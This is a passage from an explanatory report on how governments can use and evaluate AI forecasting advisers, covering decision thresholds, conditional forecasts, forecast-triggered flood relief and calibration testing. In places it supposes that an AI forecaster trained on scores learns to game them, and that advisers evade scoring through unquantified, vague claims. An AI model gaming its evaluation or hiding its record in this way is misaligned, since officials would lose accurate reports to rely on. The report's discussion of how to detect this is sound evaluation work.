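One official whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed thought that most high-stakes foreign policy choices do not depend on whether a risk is 20% or 40%. At the port, the £20 million barriers only break even at 20%, but at 40% they prevent an average of £40 million in damage, a net gain of £20 million each time. If the threshold were 5% or 70%, the official's point would hold for the port, because both probabilities would lead to the same choice.

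Cheap precautions against large losses are worth taking even when the probability is very low. A foreign ministry should keep an up-to-date list of its citizens in an unstable country even if the chance of a coup is 1%. Drastic and irreversible measures, such as attacking a country to forestall an invasion, are justified only when the threat is close to certain. The choices in between tend to involve expensive but temporary precautions, such as withdrawing embassy staff, calling up reservists, releasing relief money before a flood or ordering vaccines before an outbreak has spread. Ministers often face these choices, and a move in the forecast from 20% to 40% is most likely to change the best decision in such cases.

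Large decisions also break up into smaller ones of this kind. A minister worried about a coup has options between waiting and closing the embassy. Suppose the minister would reserve aircraft at a 10% chance of a coup, send staff's families home at 25% and close the embassy at 50%. If the forecast rises from 20% to 40%, the minister would send the families home but keep the embassy open. The interviewee may have been thinking of the final step, which usually gets the most attention.

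However, small differences in probability near the threshold matter little. At 22%, officials who wrongly left the barriers in storage would cost the port only £2 million. A forecaster helps the port more by moving the probability well past the threshold, as A does, than by settling whether it is 19% or 21%.

Ministers who object that nobody can put a price on a coup can still use the rule by working backwards from a decision. A minister who declines a precaution when the forecast probability is 40% is judging that it costs more than two-fifths of the loss it would prevent, and colleagues can then argue about whether that is true. Sometimes ministers care most about the consequences for themselves. Newspapers will blame a minister for a needless evacuation this month, whereas a successor may have to answer for a coup next year. The minister will then want a higher probability before acting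 than is best for the country, and a more accurate forecast won't change that.

### Forecasts of what a policy would do

The port's barriers always work. Most policies only reduce a risk, and for those the rule needs two probabilities: the chance of the loss if the government does nothing (p₀) and the chance if it acts (p₁). Acting is worth the cost when

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

Suppose a coup would cost £100 million, and an aid package costing £20 million would cut its probability from 40% to 25%. The package reduces the expected loss by £15 million, which is less than its price, so it is not worth buying even though 40% is twice the old threshold. The decision depends on how much the aid would lower the probability, which even a perfectly accurate forecast of 40% leaves out. The State Department's counternarcotics bureau had no such estimate when it used the coca forecasts.

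Conditional forecasts can mislead about causes, even though they seem to supply what is missing. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the economy will suffer if a particular party wins the next election. The party may win because the economy is already weak, and the weakness may continue whoever is in office. The invented figures below show how misleading such a forecast can be.

| State of the economy before the election | Chance of this | Chance that the opposition wins | Chance of a bad economy next year, whoever wins |
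|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 80% | 70% |
| Sound | 50% | 40% | 20% |

In this example, who wins the election has no effect on the economy. The correct conditional forecast of a bad economy is still about 53% if the opposition wins and about 33% if it loses, because most opposition victories happen when the economy is already weak. A voter who attributed the 20-point gap to the opposition's policies would be mistaken.

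Ministers face a worse version of the problem because they choose policies in response to danger. Governments evacuate embassies when coups look likely, so a well-calibrated forecaster will give a higher chance of a coup given an evacuation than given none. This doesn't show that evacuations cause coups. The minister wants to know what would happen if the government evacuated in exactly the circumstances it faces now.

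One remedy is to add those circumstances to the condition. In the table, a forecaster who is told that the economy is already weak gives 70% whoever wins, and the illusion disappears. The specialists Alexander spoke to described a causal forecast as a combination of such conditional forecasts. Ten yes-or-no circumstances make 1,024 combinations. No human team would forecast each one, but an AI forecaster could for a modest fee. At least one company tries something similar, though Alexander knows of no study of how well it works.

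More combinations will not help if the forecaster leaves out the circumstance that matters, such as a private warning that prompted the evacuation. A forecaster can also hold too much constant. If a policy works by restoring investors' confidence, a forecaster who fixes the level of confidence in advance will wrongly find that the policy does nothing.

Companies already sell both kinds of forecast. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* describes one tool that forecasts an outcome with and without a condition, and another that forecasts the outcome under each option when the customer controls the choice. Separating the two is sensible, but the company offers no evidence that either is accurate. It also tells customers that if the forecasts with and without a condition are nearly the same, the condition has no bearing on the outcome. However, a model that failed to take the condition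 into account would also produce nearly identical forecasts.

### How AI systems do on conditional questions

Researchers can't score such forecasts just by waiting, because they never see what the rejected policy would have done. According to Alexander, the AI systems that did worse on conditional questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier test seemed not to have fully grasped the idea of a conditional question.

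The institute has since turned to simulated worlds, which it can rerun from the same point as often as it likes. IARPA had proposed much the same method in 2017. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) used it to test 24 language models. One of the worlds was *FreeCiv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. The researchers paused eight games between computer-run civilisations at turn 60 and continued each one 1,000 times from there to measure how often any event followed. They gave each model a report on the state of the game and had it estimate the probability of an event. They then gave it one true fact about what happened afterwards and let it revise its estimate.

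When the fact should have moved the probability by more than 5 points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. This suggests that they now understand what a condition is. They were bad at judging how far to move, and on average their revised forecasts were no better than their first ones. Their score, the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability, averaged 0.119, which is a typical miss of roughly 34 percentage points. A forecaster who ignored the fact and used the base rate from the other games would have scored 0.064, and no model beat that.

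Most of this error probably came from misjudging the game rather than from ignoring the new fact. Someone who knew the true probability before the fact came out, and then ignored the fact, would have scored only 0.015. The models also did worse than the base rate on ordinary questions about *FreeCiv*. They had only a written report on one game, while the base rate drew on the outcomes of the other games.

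The second test was closer to the question a minister would ask. In a simulated epidemic among 5,000 people, the models forecast how many more would catch the disease by day 40 and day 60 if a given share of them received a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models did much better than a forecast that ignored the vaccine. Their errors were largest when only a quarter of people received it and smallest at 90%, probably because an epidemic stops when nearly everyone is protected. Partial measures, which were harder to forecast, are more common in government. The models also had the vaccine's exact effectiveness, which a health minister seldom knows in advance.

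A standard set of textbook equations, using only the figures in the report, beat 17 of the 24 models on the same epidemics without a vaccine. A health department that has its own epidemic model should not replace it with a chatbot.

A third simulation, of cities, tested forecasts of rare events, which had an average probability of 1.5%. The models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%, though more capable models exaggerated less. This matters for cheap precautions, which can be worth taking even when the danger is unlikely. An official who relied on any of these models and acted whenever the forecast exceeded 3% would act against far too many remote dangers.

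These results probably understate what the best AI forecasters can do. The models used the lowest reasoning setting wherever it was adjustable, had no search tools, and did not combine answers from several runs. It is also unclear how far performance in a game carries over to politics. The models' ranking in the simulations closely matched their ranking on Metaculus (a correlation of 0.90) but only loosely matched their ranking on the institute's own ForecastBench (0.37).

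The institute is preparing a benchmark for conditional questions, and in November 2026 Alexander expected results within a few months. It also runs a dashboard, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), on which several AI models estimate the risk of catastrophes every week. They also estimate how these risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. The institute hopes this will help people study the effect of policy, but the election problem applies here too. AI might advance slowly because governments had regulated it strictly, and the regulation itself might have made the world safer.

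### Relief money tied to a forecast

Humanitarian agencies have gone further than any ministry in letting forecasts trigger action. They usually raise money after a disaster, although there is often time to act between the warning and the flood. In *Forecast-based financing*, Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues (2015) proposed matching actions to threshold probabilities in advance and giving agencies a mandate to act once a forecast reached the threshold. According to the Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre, agencies agree the actions with weather services and the communities at risk, and budget for each one. They accept that they will sometimes "act in vain" because the disaster does not come.

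The United Nations tried this on the Jamuna River in Bangladesh in 2020. The first trigger was a forecast, made ten days ahead, of a more than 50% chance that the river would spend three consecutive days above a flow it reaches about once in five years. The forecast met that condition on 4 July, and the World Food Programme began telephoning poor households to check their details. On 11 July the forecast water level passed a second trigger, which released the money. The first payments went out three days later, and 23,434 households eventually received cash worth about two weeks' food. After the 2019 flood, similar payments had arrived 100 days after the water peaked.

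*The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) compared these households with others on the same lists that missed out because they had no working account with the programme's mobile-money company. About 11% of the households sent cash later recalled going a whole day without food during the flood, compared with 29% of the others. The households sent cash were also more likely to have moved people and animals to safety. Three months after the payment, their children were about 5% more likely to be eating three meals a day. Because the study was not randomised, the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. It also compared early cash with no cash, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from paying before the flood.

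*Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 438 villages in Bangladesh and Nepal received the same sum of cash either within days of the flood trigger or a month or more after the flood. A few weeks after the flood, the households that had already been paid scored 2.4% higher on a measure of diet and were less depressed and more satisfied with their lives. Once the others had been paid, the two groups were about equal, so the early households had benefited without losing out later. The effects were modest. In Nepal even the early cash mostly arrived just after the flood's peak, so the trial supports fast payment more firmly than it supports payment before the flood.

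Neither study tested a false alarm, because the floods came each time. The threshold rule shows how much false alarms matter. Cash for poor families does some good even in a dry year, so a payment in vain wastes only part of its cost. Suppose a £20 million payment is worth £100 million to the recipients if there is a flood and £10 million if there is not. It is worth making when

p > (20 − 10) / (100 − 10)

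which is about 11%, instead of the 20% that applies when a payment in a dry year is worth nothing. Pople and colleagues make the same point without the arithmetic, and add that Bangladesh's river forecasts are unusually accurate. Where forecasts are worse, agencies would have to work out again whether acting early pays. A fund with little money may also have good reason to set a trigger as high as 50%, since whatever it spends on a false alarm is not there for the next flood.

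The approach is spreading. When El Niño, the Pacific warming that disrupts rainfall around the world, returned in 2026, the UN's relief chief had up to $100 million ready to spend, according to allAfrica's *East Africa* (2026). In September the UN released money for Madagascar before a forecast drought. A UN platform aims to secure more than $3 billion in such funding by 2030, according to FAO's *UN launches Disaster Risk Financing Platform at COP31* (2026).

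But a forecast can trigger payments only if someone has already set the money aside. *The Forecast Worked. The Money Did Not* (Roberts, 2026), a commentator's newsletter on hunger, reports that donors had months of warning about the same El Niño but by November had paid about a fifth of what was needed. In the Karamoja region of Uganda, drought destroyed about 98% of crops, as forecasters had expected. Bangladesh differed because people there had agreed the trigger, the action and the budget before anyone knew whether there would be a flood, so no official had to choose to believe the forecast in July.

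A government could treat an AI forecast the same way, for instance by releasing money for refugee shelters when the chance of a civil war next door passes 30%. Officials who doubt that probabilities are useful would have to think about them only once, when setting the trigger. But the forecast would be harder to trust. Rivers rise often enough for hydrologists to check their forecasts, while few countries have enough civil wars to check forecasts of them. Publishing a forecast can also change what a rebel army does, but it doesn't change how far a river rises.

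### Warnings that prevent the event

Suppose a coup has an 80% chance of succeeding if the government does nothing and a 10% chance if it arrests the plotters. The government will arrest them whenever the forecast is above 20%. If a forecaster publishes 80%, the government makes the arrests and the true chance falls to 10%. If the forecaster publishes 10%, the government does nothing and the true chance stays at 80%. Any published figure above or below 20% will be wrong because of how the government responds to it.

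Scoring forecasts makes matters worse by penalizing warnings that work. If a forecaster gives ten such warnings of 80%, and the government acts on all of them but one coup still succeeds, the forecaster's Brier score is 0.58. Someone who always said 50% would get a much better score of 0.25. A rival who privately wrote down 10% each time, expecting the government to act on the warnings, would score 0.09. Anyone choosing between the forecasters by score would reject the one who had prevented about seven coups. An AI forecaster would face the same penalty, and if its developers trained it on such scores, it would learn to forecast what happens after others have raised the alarm.

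The forecaster can avoid this problem by publishing two figures, 80% if the government does nothing and 10% if it makes the arrests. The second figure then scores 0.09 over the ten cases. The first, which persuaded the government to act, can't be scored because the government always acted. Scoring only the warnings that governments ignored would give a biased sample, because officials tend to ignore the warnings they find least convincing. Coups would probably follow fewer of those warnings, making the forecaster look too alarmist. This is the same as the election problem, and it would also affect Lehner and colleagues' proposal to compare forecasts that influenced events with those that did not.

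Flood relief avoids the difficulty because it reduces the harm without changing what was forecast. The payments in Bangladesh reduced hunger but did not affect the river's flow, so hydrologists can score their forecasts as usual while economists measure whether the cash helped. Other departments could separate the two evaluations in the same way where part of the danger is beyond their control. For example, a health ministry can score forecasts of how many infected travellers will arrive and judge its vaccination campaign separately.

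Security forecasts can often change the events they predict. Plotters who learn of a warning may postpone a coup, and an army on a border may delay an invasion. For example, American officials wrongly expected Russia to invade Ukraine on two dates. They may have been mistaken from the start, or Russia may have waited because they published the intelligence, and a scorer can't tell which.

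## How to measure the calibration of an AI adviser

A department can keep a fair record of an AI adviser's forecasts on questions that the department's own actions hardly affect, such as foreign elections, river levels and oil prices. The department has to separate calibration from the other components of the Brier score to learn whether officials can take the adviser's percentages at face value.

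### Splitting the Brier score

Statisticians put forecasts with the same probability into groups and split the score into three parts:

Brier score = base-rate uncertainty − discrimination + calibration error

Base-rate uncertainty is b × (1 − b), where b is the base rate, the share of all events that happened. It depends only on the questions, and it equals the score of a forecaster who gave every event the probability b. Discrimination is the average of (g − b)² over all forecasts, where g is the share of events that happened within a forecast's group. It is large when g varies widely between groups. Calibration error is the average of (f − g)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave. It is zero when f equals g in every group.

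Flood forecaster A, who advised the port, gave a 40% chance of a flood on 20 occasions, and floods occurred on 8 of them. On another 80 occasions A gave a 2.5% chance, and floods occurred on 2. The base rate is 10%, so base-rate uncertainty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Discrimination is 0.2 × (0.4 − 0.1)² + 0.8 × (0.025 − 0.1)² = 0.0225. Calibration error is zero because floods occurred exactly as often as forecast at both probabilities. The Brier score is therefore 0.09 − 0.0225 = 0.0675.

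If A had said 60% on the 20 dangerous occasions, its discrimination would be the same, because the same occasions would still be grouped together. Its calibration error would be 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.4)², or 0.008. The table compares this mistake with two others.

| Forecast on the 20 dangerous occasions | Forecast on the other 80 | Calibration error | Brier score | Decision thresholds at which ministers choose wrongly |
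|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.5% | 0 | 0.0675 | None |
| 60% | 2.5% | 0.008 | 0.0755 | 40% to 60% |
| 15% | 2.5% | 0.0125 | 0.08 | 15% to 40% |
| 40% | 0% | 0.0005 | 0.068 | 0% to 2.5% |

Saying 60% instead of 40% would not harm the port, because its threshold is 20% and officials would put up the barriers either way, but it would harm a minister whose precaution costs £50 million and prevents a loss of £100 million, which makes the threshold 50%. Over the 100 occasions, that minister would act 20 times, for £1,000 million, and lose £200 million in the two floods that came on other days, an average of £12 million an occasion. Never acting would have cost £10 million an occasion. This minister would be better off without the forecasts, even though their Brier score is better than the base rate's (0.0755 against 0.09).

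Rounding 2.5% down to zero, as the forecasters in Tetlock's 25-year study had to do, can be just as harmful. A £1 million precaution that prevents a £100 million flood loss is worth taking every time, at an average cost of £1 million. An official who skipped it whenever the forecast was zero would pay £2.2 million on average, because two floods would strike without it.

The split also guards against unfair comparisons. Floods at the port were rare, so base-rate uncertainty was only 0.09, and A's forecasts accounted for a quarter of it. For Canada's intelligence analysts, base-rate uncertainty was 0.240, and their forecasts accounted for 76% of it. A's score of 0.0675 looks better than the analysts' 0.074 because A started with much less uncertainty.

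Separating calibration error from discrimination can also help a department choose between two advisers with similar scores. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, simulated AI forecasters answering about 350 questions each. Two of them scored 0.1945 and 0.1960. The one with the lower, slightly better score had more discrimination (0.065 against 0.059) but also twice the calibration error (0.011 against 0.005). It would clearly be the better purchase despite the similar scores, because a formula like Mandel and Barnes's can remove most calibration error afterwards but cannot add discrimination. Without any calibration error, the two would score about 0.185 and 0.191.

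### How many forecasts are enough

Chance affects all of these figures. Suppose an adviser gives 90% to 50 events. If it is perfectly calibrated, about 45 of them will happen, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 2. Such an adviser would still get 41 or fewer about 6% of the time, and an official who checked ten groups like this would have about a 45% chance of finding at least one shortfall that large. An adviser whose "90%" events really happen 80% of the time would also often get 41 or fewer.

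That overconfident adviser is wrong twice as often as it should be. A department needs roughly 80 of its 90% forecasts to have a four-in-five chance of catching it, while wrongly accusing a calibrated adviser no more than 5% of the time. Catching the equivalent fault in 1% forecasts, where the events really happen 2% of the time, takes roughly 900 forecasts. A foreign ministry that asked once a year about coups in 50 countries would need 18 years to collect that many. Several governments could collect them sooner by pooling their records.

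Showing that an adviser is better than a strong rival takes even longer. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov measure an AI forecaster's edge over a prediction market by subtracting its squared error from the market's on each question. Suppose the market puts the chance of an event at 60% and the adviser puts it at 80%. If the event happens, the adviser gains 0.16 − 0.04, or 0.12. If it doesn't, the adviser loses 0.28. A realistic average edge is perhaps 0.02, which is small compared with these swings.

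By one paper's calculation, detecting an edge of 0.02 over the market takes about 350 forecasts, and detecting an edge of 0.01 takes 1,392. This assumes the adviser typically differs from the market by 15 percentage points, each event has about a 50% chance of happening, and the outcomes are independent. In the paper's simulation, three forecasters that knew more than the market had average edges of 0.003 to 0.005 after 350 questions, and chance could easily have produced all three edges.

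Canada's division made about 220 scorable forecasts a year. At that rate, making 350 forecasts would take more than a year and a half, and few AI models stay current that long. An AI adviser can answer many more questions than 15 analysts, but somebody still has to write the questions and wait for the outcomes.

### Why grouping forecasts distorts the result

Canada's analysts chose from nine fixed probabilities, so their forecasts were already grouped. AI forecasters give figures such as 37% or 8.5%, and few forecasts match exactly, so evaluators sort them into bins, such as 30% to 40%. They then compare the average forecast in each bin with how often the predicted events happened. The average gap, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin, is the expected calibration error, the usual measure for AI systems.

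*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes two faults in measuring calibration with bins. Chance affects the averages in each bin, and opposite errors within a bin can cancel out.

The chance variation always pushes the measure upwards, because a gap in either direction counts as an error. If a perfectly calibrated adviser makes 100 forecasts, spread evenly over ten bins, luck alone will produce an expected calibration error of about 10 percentage points. With 1,000 forecasts it would be about 3 points. An evaluator who compared a new adviser's short record with an old adviser's long one would probably conclude that the new one was worse calibrated, even if both were perfect.

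According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), this bias becomes negligible only when there are few bins relative to the number of forecasts. But wide bins make it easier for errors to cancel. Suppose a bin covering 60% to 80% holds 50 forecasts of 62%, of which 39 came true, and 50 forecasts of 78%, of which 31 did. The average forecast is 70% and 70 of the 100 events happened, so the bin looks perfectly calibrated. But a minister who wanted to act only when the probability was at least 70% would have made the wrong choice for both groups, acting on the one where 62% of the events happened and not on the one where 78% did.

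Mandel and Barnes found a similar pattern in Canada. The analysts' average forecast matched the overall base rate almost exactly, but their forecasts were too cautious at both ends of the scale. An evaluator who put all the forecasts in one bin would have missed the excess caution.

Small changes to the bins can also change the result. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives a toy example with nine forecasts, where going from five bins to ten leaves five bins empty and two with only one forecast each. A company that can choose the bins after seeing the results can pick the ones that make its adviser look better calibrated.

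The simplest way to reduce this bias is to put the same number of forecasts in each bin. Another is to subtract the error that chance would produce. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) recommends corrected measures of this kind for testing, because tests using the uncorrected measure reject well-calibrated models too often. In the group of 50 forecasts at 90%, 41 of the events (82%) happened, so the squared gap is 0.0064. Chance accounts for about 0.82 × 0.18 / 49, or 0.0030, which is nearly half of that gap. In a small sample the corrected figure can fall slightly below zero, which means that the evaluator found no sign of miscalibration.

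Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, remove the choice of bins altogether. Their method, called CORP, assumes only that events with higher forecasts should happen at least as often as events with lower ones. A computer sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and merges neighbours wherever the results break that rule. For example:

| Forecast | Events that happened | Share before merging | Share after merging |
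|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 of 10 | 30% | 25% |
| 30% | 2 of 10 | 20% | 25% |
| 60% | 5 of 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 9 of 10 | 90% | 90% |

Events forecast at 30% happened less often than events forecast at 20%, so the computer merges the two sets into one group, in which 5 of 20 events happened. Two evaluators with the same data will always get the same groups, and the method also splits the Brier score into components. Even a perfectly calibrated adviser will show some calibration error on a short record, so evaluators can add bands to the chart that show how far such an adviser's results would stray by chance, as *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) illustrates. A department should worry about its adviser when the curve leaves the bands, especially near a threshold that its ministers use.

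### A test a department could run

The questions should come from ministers' real business. Each month an official from outside the team that bought the adviser could draw a random sample of submissions, committee papers and requests for briefing. The official would turn each item into a question with a defined event, a deadline and a named source for the outcome. If the buyers or the company chose the questions, they could favour the kind the adviser does well on.

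The adviser then gives its probabilities, and someone independent stores them before any outcome is known. Foresight Arena does this with cryptography. Each AI forecaster publishes a code computed from its forecasts and a secret number. After the deadline, it reveals the forecasts and the number so that anyone can check that they produce the same code. A ministry could use this method for classified forecasts by publishing the codes at once and later showing the forecasts only to an auditor, who could confirm that nobody had changed them.

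Some outcomes will be ambiguous however carefully officials write the questions. In Canada, about 20% of the numerical forecasts had ambiguous outcomes. Two people who have not seen the forecasts should judge each outcome, and a third should settle disagreements. If the third person can't decide, it is better to drop the question for every forecaster and publish the number dropped than to code the outcome as 0.5. Coding it as 0.5 would reward vagueness, because an adviser that said 50% would get a perfect score.

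Evaluators also need a rule for missing answers. In a test of six language models by Li and colleagues, one model lost about 350 of its 1,502 answers on newer questions because the researchers' software could not read them. If evaluators ignore the gaps, a system that fails mostly on hard questions will look better than it is. They could instead replace every missing answer with the base rate, which officials would have had to fall back on.

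Scoring forecasts too early can also make a well-calibrated adviser look badly calibrated. Suppose an adviser gives a 20% chance to each of 100 events with a December deadline, and ten have happened by the end of June. Only those ten questions are settled, because the other 90 events could still happen. An evaluator who scored the settled questions in June would find that the adviser had given 20% to ten events that all happened, for a Brier score of 0.64. If 20 events have happened by the December deadline, the full set of forecasts will score 0.16 and be perfectly calibrated. Evaluators should therefore wait until a question's deadline has passed before scoring it, even if the event happens earlier.

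A department should break an adviser's scores down by topic and by how far ahead it was forecasting. Li and colleagues found that each model's scores varied several times more between topics than the Claude models' scores varied between versions. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sport, so its overall average would mislead both a foreign ministry and a sports ministry. But there were only 34 geopolitical questions. On the same 34, Opus 4.6 scored a much worse 0.229, though it was only slightly worse than its predecessor overall, so some of these differences are probably luck. Li and colleagues treated scores on topics with fewer than 20 questions as only a rough guide, and a department judging calibration should set a much higher minimum.

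Every score needs something to compare it with, on the same questions and at the same moment:

| Comparison | What it shows | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Whether the adviser knows anything about the particular case | Officials must fix it in advance from past cases |
| Market price | Whether the adviser adds to what is already public | An adviser that copies the price gets an edge of exactly zero. Many ministerial questions have no market |
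| The department's analysts | Whether the adviser improves on current advice | Analysts and adviser must commit to a number before seeing each other's |

Evaluators should compare two forecasters by subtracting one's squared error from the other's on each question, because a hard question then counts against both. Li and colleagues compared versions of Claude this way, and drew thousands of random samples of the questions to see how much the average difference might vary.

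The record should start again whenever the model changes. Opus 4.6 scored 0.009 worse than Opus 4.1, a small gap but unlikely to be due to chance. This shows that an upgrade can make forecasts worse, though both were older models without search tools, so the result is little help in choosing the best current model. The record should also note the exact version, the instructions and the search tools, because changing any of them makes a different forecaster. Before switching, a department can run the old and new versions side by side on all its open questions. Testing the new version on closed questions would be quicker, but it may already have had access to the answers.

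### Traps that remain

Many of a ministry's questions depend on the same event. Fifty forecasts about inflation, shipping and fuel prices in different countries may all depend on whether a war closes one strait. If the correlation between any two outcomes is 0.1, 50 forecasts give only as much evidence about calibration as 8 or 9 unconnected ones. If a calibrated adviser gave all 50 a 90% chance, the expected number to happen would be 45, with a standard deviation of about 5, compared with about 2 if the outcomes were unconnected. Evaluators should group questions by their common cause and count each group as one piece of evidence when they calculate the margin of error. They should also not count daily updates of one forecast as new evidence.

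A second AI adviser is also a weaker check than it seems, because two systems that agree may share a mistake. On the newer questions in Li and colleagues' test, the average correlation between different models' squared errors was 0.62, and the Claude models tended to hedge in the same way.

An adviser cannot improve its expected Brier score by hedging. If the true chance of an event is q and the adviser forecasts p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. An adviser that thinks an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 if it forecasts 70% and 0.25 if it forecasts either 50% or 90%. But an adviser that always forecasts the base rate, like Analyst A, would pass a test of calibration alone. A contract should therefore set a minimum for discrimination as well as a maximum for calibration error.

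Advisers can also escape scoring by making forecasts without probabilities. A memo might give a 35% chance that a coalition will collapse, then add that its finance minister could resign and that early elections might follow. The minister reading the memo may act on the last two forecasts, but they can't be scored without probabilities. About 16% of the forecasts Mandel and Barnes studied used words like "could" and "might", and counting them as 50% worsened the mean Brier score from 0.074 to 0.097. A department could apply the same penalty by listing every forecast in a sample of memos and counting any without a probability as 50%. This would give the adviser's developers a reason to make it state a probability or leave the remark out.

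Finally, an adviser may answer the same question differently when an official rewords it. Officials can check for this by asking the same version of the adviser whether a government will fall by 30 June and, separately, whether it will still be in office after that date. If the answers are 30% and 80%, they add up to 110% instead of 100%. Friedman found the same average total when he asked officials opposite questions. A minister who acts when the chance of collapse is above 25% would act on the first answer but not on the second, which implies a 20% chance. Officials can also check that the adviser doesn't rate a collapse by June as more likely than a collapse by December, or rate a war starting and oil passing $150 a barrel as more likely than a war starting.

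The checks don't require known outcomes, so a department can run them on the first day, including on secret or distant questions that it may never be able to score. Mandel and Barnes cite research in which adjusting people's related estimates to make them consistent improved calibration and discrimination. In the example, officials could average 30% with the 20% that the other answer implies, and use 25%. But an adviser could pass the checks without being accurate, for example by answering 50% to both questions.

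### Guessing about facts

An adviser's memo also contains statements about the present, such as how many seats a coalition holds or when a treaty expires. A good forecasting record doesn't show that these statements are right. If an AI forecaster combines ten runs and one of them uses the wrong number of seats, the error may hardly affect the final probability but still appear in the written explanation.

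Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has a benchmark that covers both factual recall and whether a model recognises gaps in its knowledge (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). The current version has 3,000 questions, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, which also include those it answered partially or not at all.

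Knowing many facts and admitting ignorance are evidently separate abilities. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions it didn't get right, although only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got more right. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives Fable 5.2 an accuracy of 79% and a net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) of 67, so it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, or about 57% of those it didn't get right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had rates of only 4% at some settings. The next lowest rate, 8%, belonged to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards.

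The net score gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a refusal, so guessing raises a model's expected score whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. If a wrong answer loses w points instead, guessing raises the expected score only when that chance is above w / (1 + w). A minister who wants a fact only if it is at least 90% likely to be right should set w to 9. Fable 5.2 would then score 79 − 9 × 12, or −29, while a less knowledgeable model that got 60% right, 2% wrong and left the rest blank would score 42. The test uses hard questions, so errors in an ordinary briefing should be rarer than these figures suggest, particularly if the adviser looks facts up.

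Guessing rates can change greatly from one model to the next. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%, but this is not evidence that guessing increased, because Artificial Analysis had removed questions from the test in between.

Companies' own figures can be even harder to interpret. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra and found that the stated hallucination rate changed from 4.2% to 2% that day. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate of the model's performance. OpenAI's figure is not comparable with Artificial Analysis's 51% for the same model, and a ministry could not learn from either how often the adviser guesses about the ministry's own subjects.

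A department can measure an AI adviser's calibration directly by asking it several hundred factual questions from the department's own files, requiring a probability with each answer, and scoring the results like forecasts. Some of the questions should have no answer in any source the adviser can reach, so the right response is to admit ignorance. Officials already know the answers, so they can repeat the test on the day a company replaces the model, whereas a new forecasting record takes months to build.

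## How to report probabilities and track records to ministers

A department that has measured its AI adviser's record still has to explain the forecast and the record to a minister, who may spend two minutes on them. Intelligence agencies have argued since the 1950s about how to do this for human analysts. Most now use phrases from an official verbal probability scale.

### From "serious possibility" to the official scales

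In March 1951 an American National Intelligence Estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that agreed the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the board had meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, much higher than the planners had assumed. He then asked the other board members, who had all approved the same wording, and their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

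Kent and a colleague tried to fix this with a table. They started with 11 phrases and attached odds to each, but decided their evidence could not support such fine distinctions. Their next version started from the odds instead and had five steps. It is the ancestor of the scales in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203, 2015) and the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), which describes the Probability Yardstick.

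| Kent, 1964 | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly not: 2–12% | Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: up to about 5% |
| | Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% |
| Probably not: 20–40% | Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% |
| Chances about even: 40–60% | Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to just under 50% |
| Probable: 63–87% | Likely: 55–80% | Likely or probable: 55–75% |
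| | Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% |
| Almost certain: 87–99% | Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% to just under 100% |

A 42% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. The British scale has gaps between its ranges, but these matter little if analysts round to the nearest 5%, except that 50% has no phrase. Other bodies use different ranges. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 60–90% at NATO, 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority and 66–100% at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

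Wide ranges can also hide what a minister needs to know. A minister who would send embassy families home at a 25% chance of a coup cannot tell from the American "unlikely" whether the risk is that high.

Kent called the colleagues who resisted his table "poets". They argued that phrases like "may well" suggest odds when the evidence is too thin to state them, and that many readers would miss precise meanings anyway. Kent admitted that the second argument was strong. He gave up on an agreed vocabulary and settled for nagging his colleagues.

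### How readers interpret the phrases

Many readers miss the official meaning of probability phrases. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 members of the public eight statements from American intelligence reports and asked what probability the writers had in mind. When the statements contained only phrases, the average match with the official ranges was 32%. It rose to 66% when the range followed the phrase in brackets, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". A link to the full table of phrases and ranges, or a box that appeared when readers moved the mouse over the phrase, barely helped. In an earlier study of climate reports, readers opened the table only about one time in eight.

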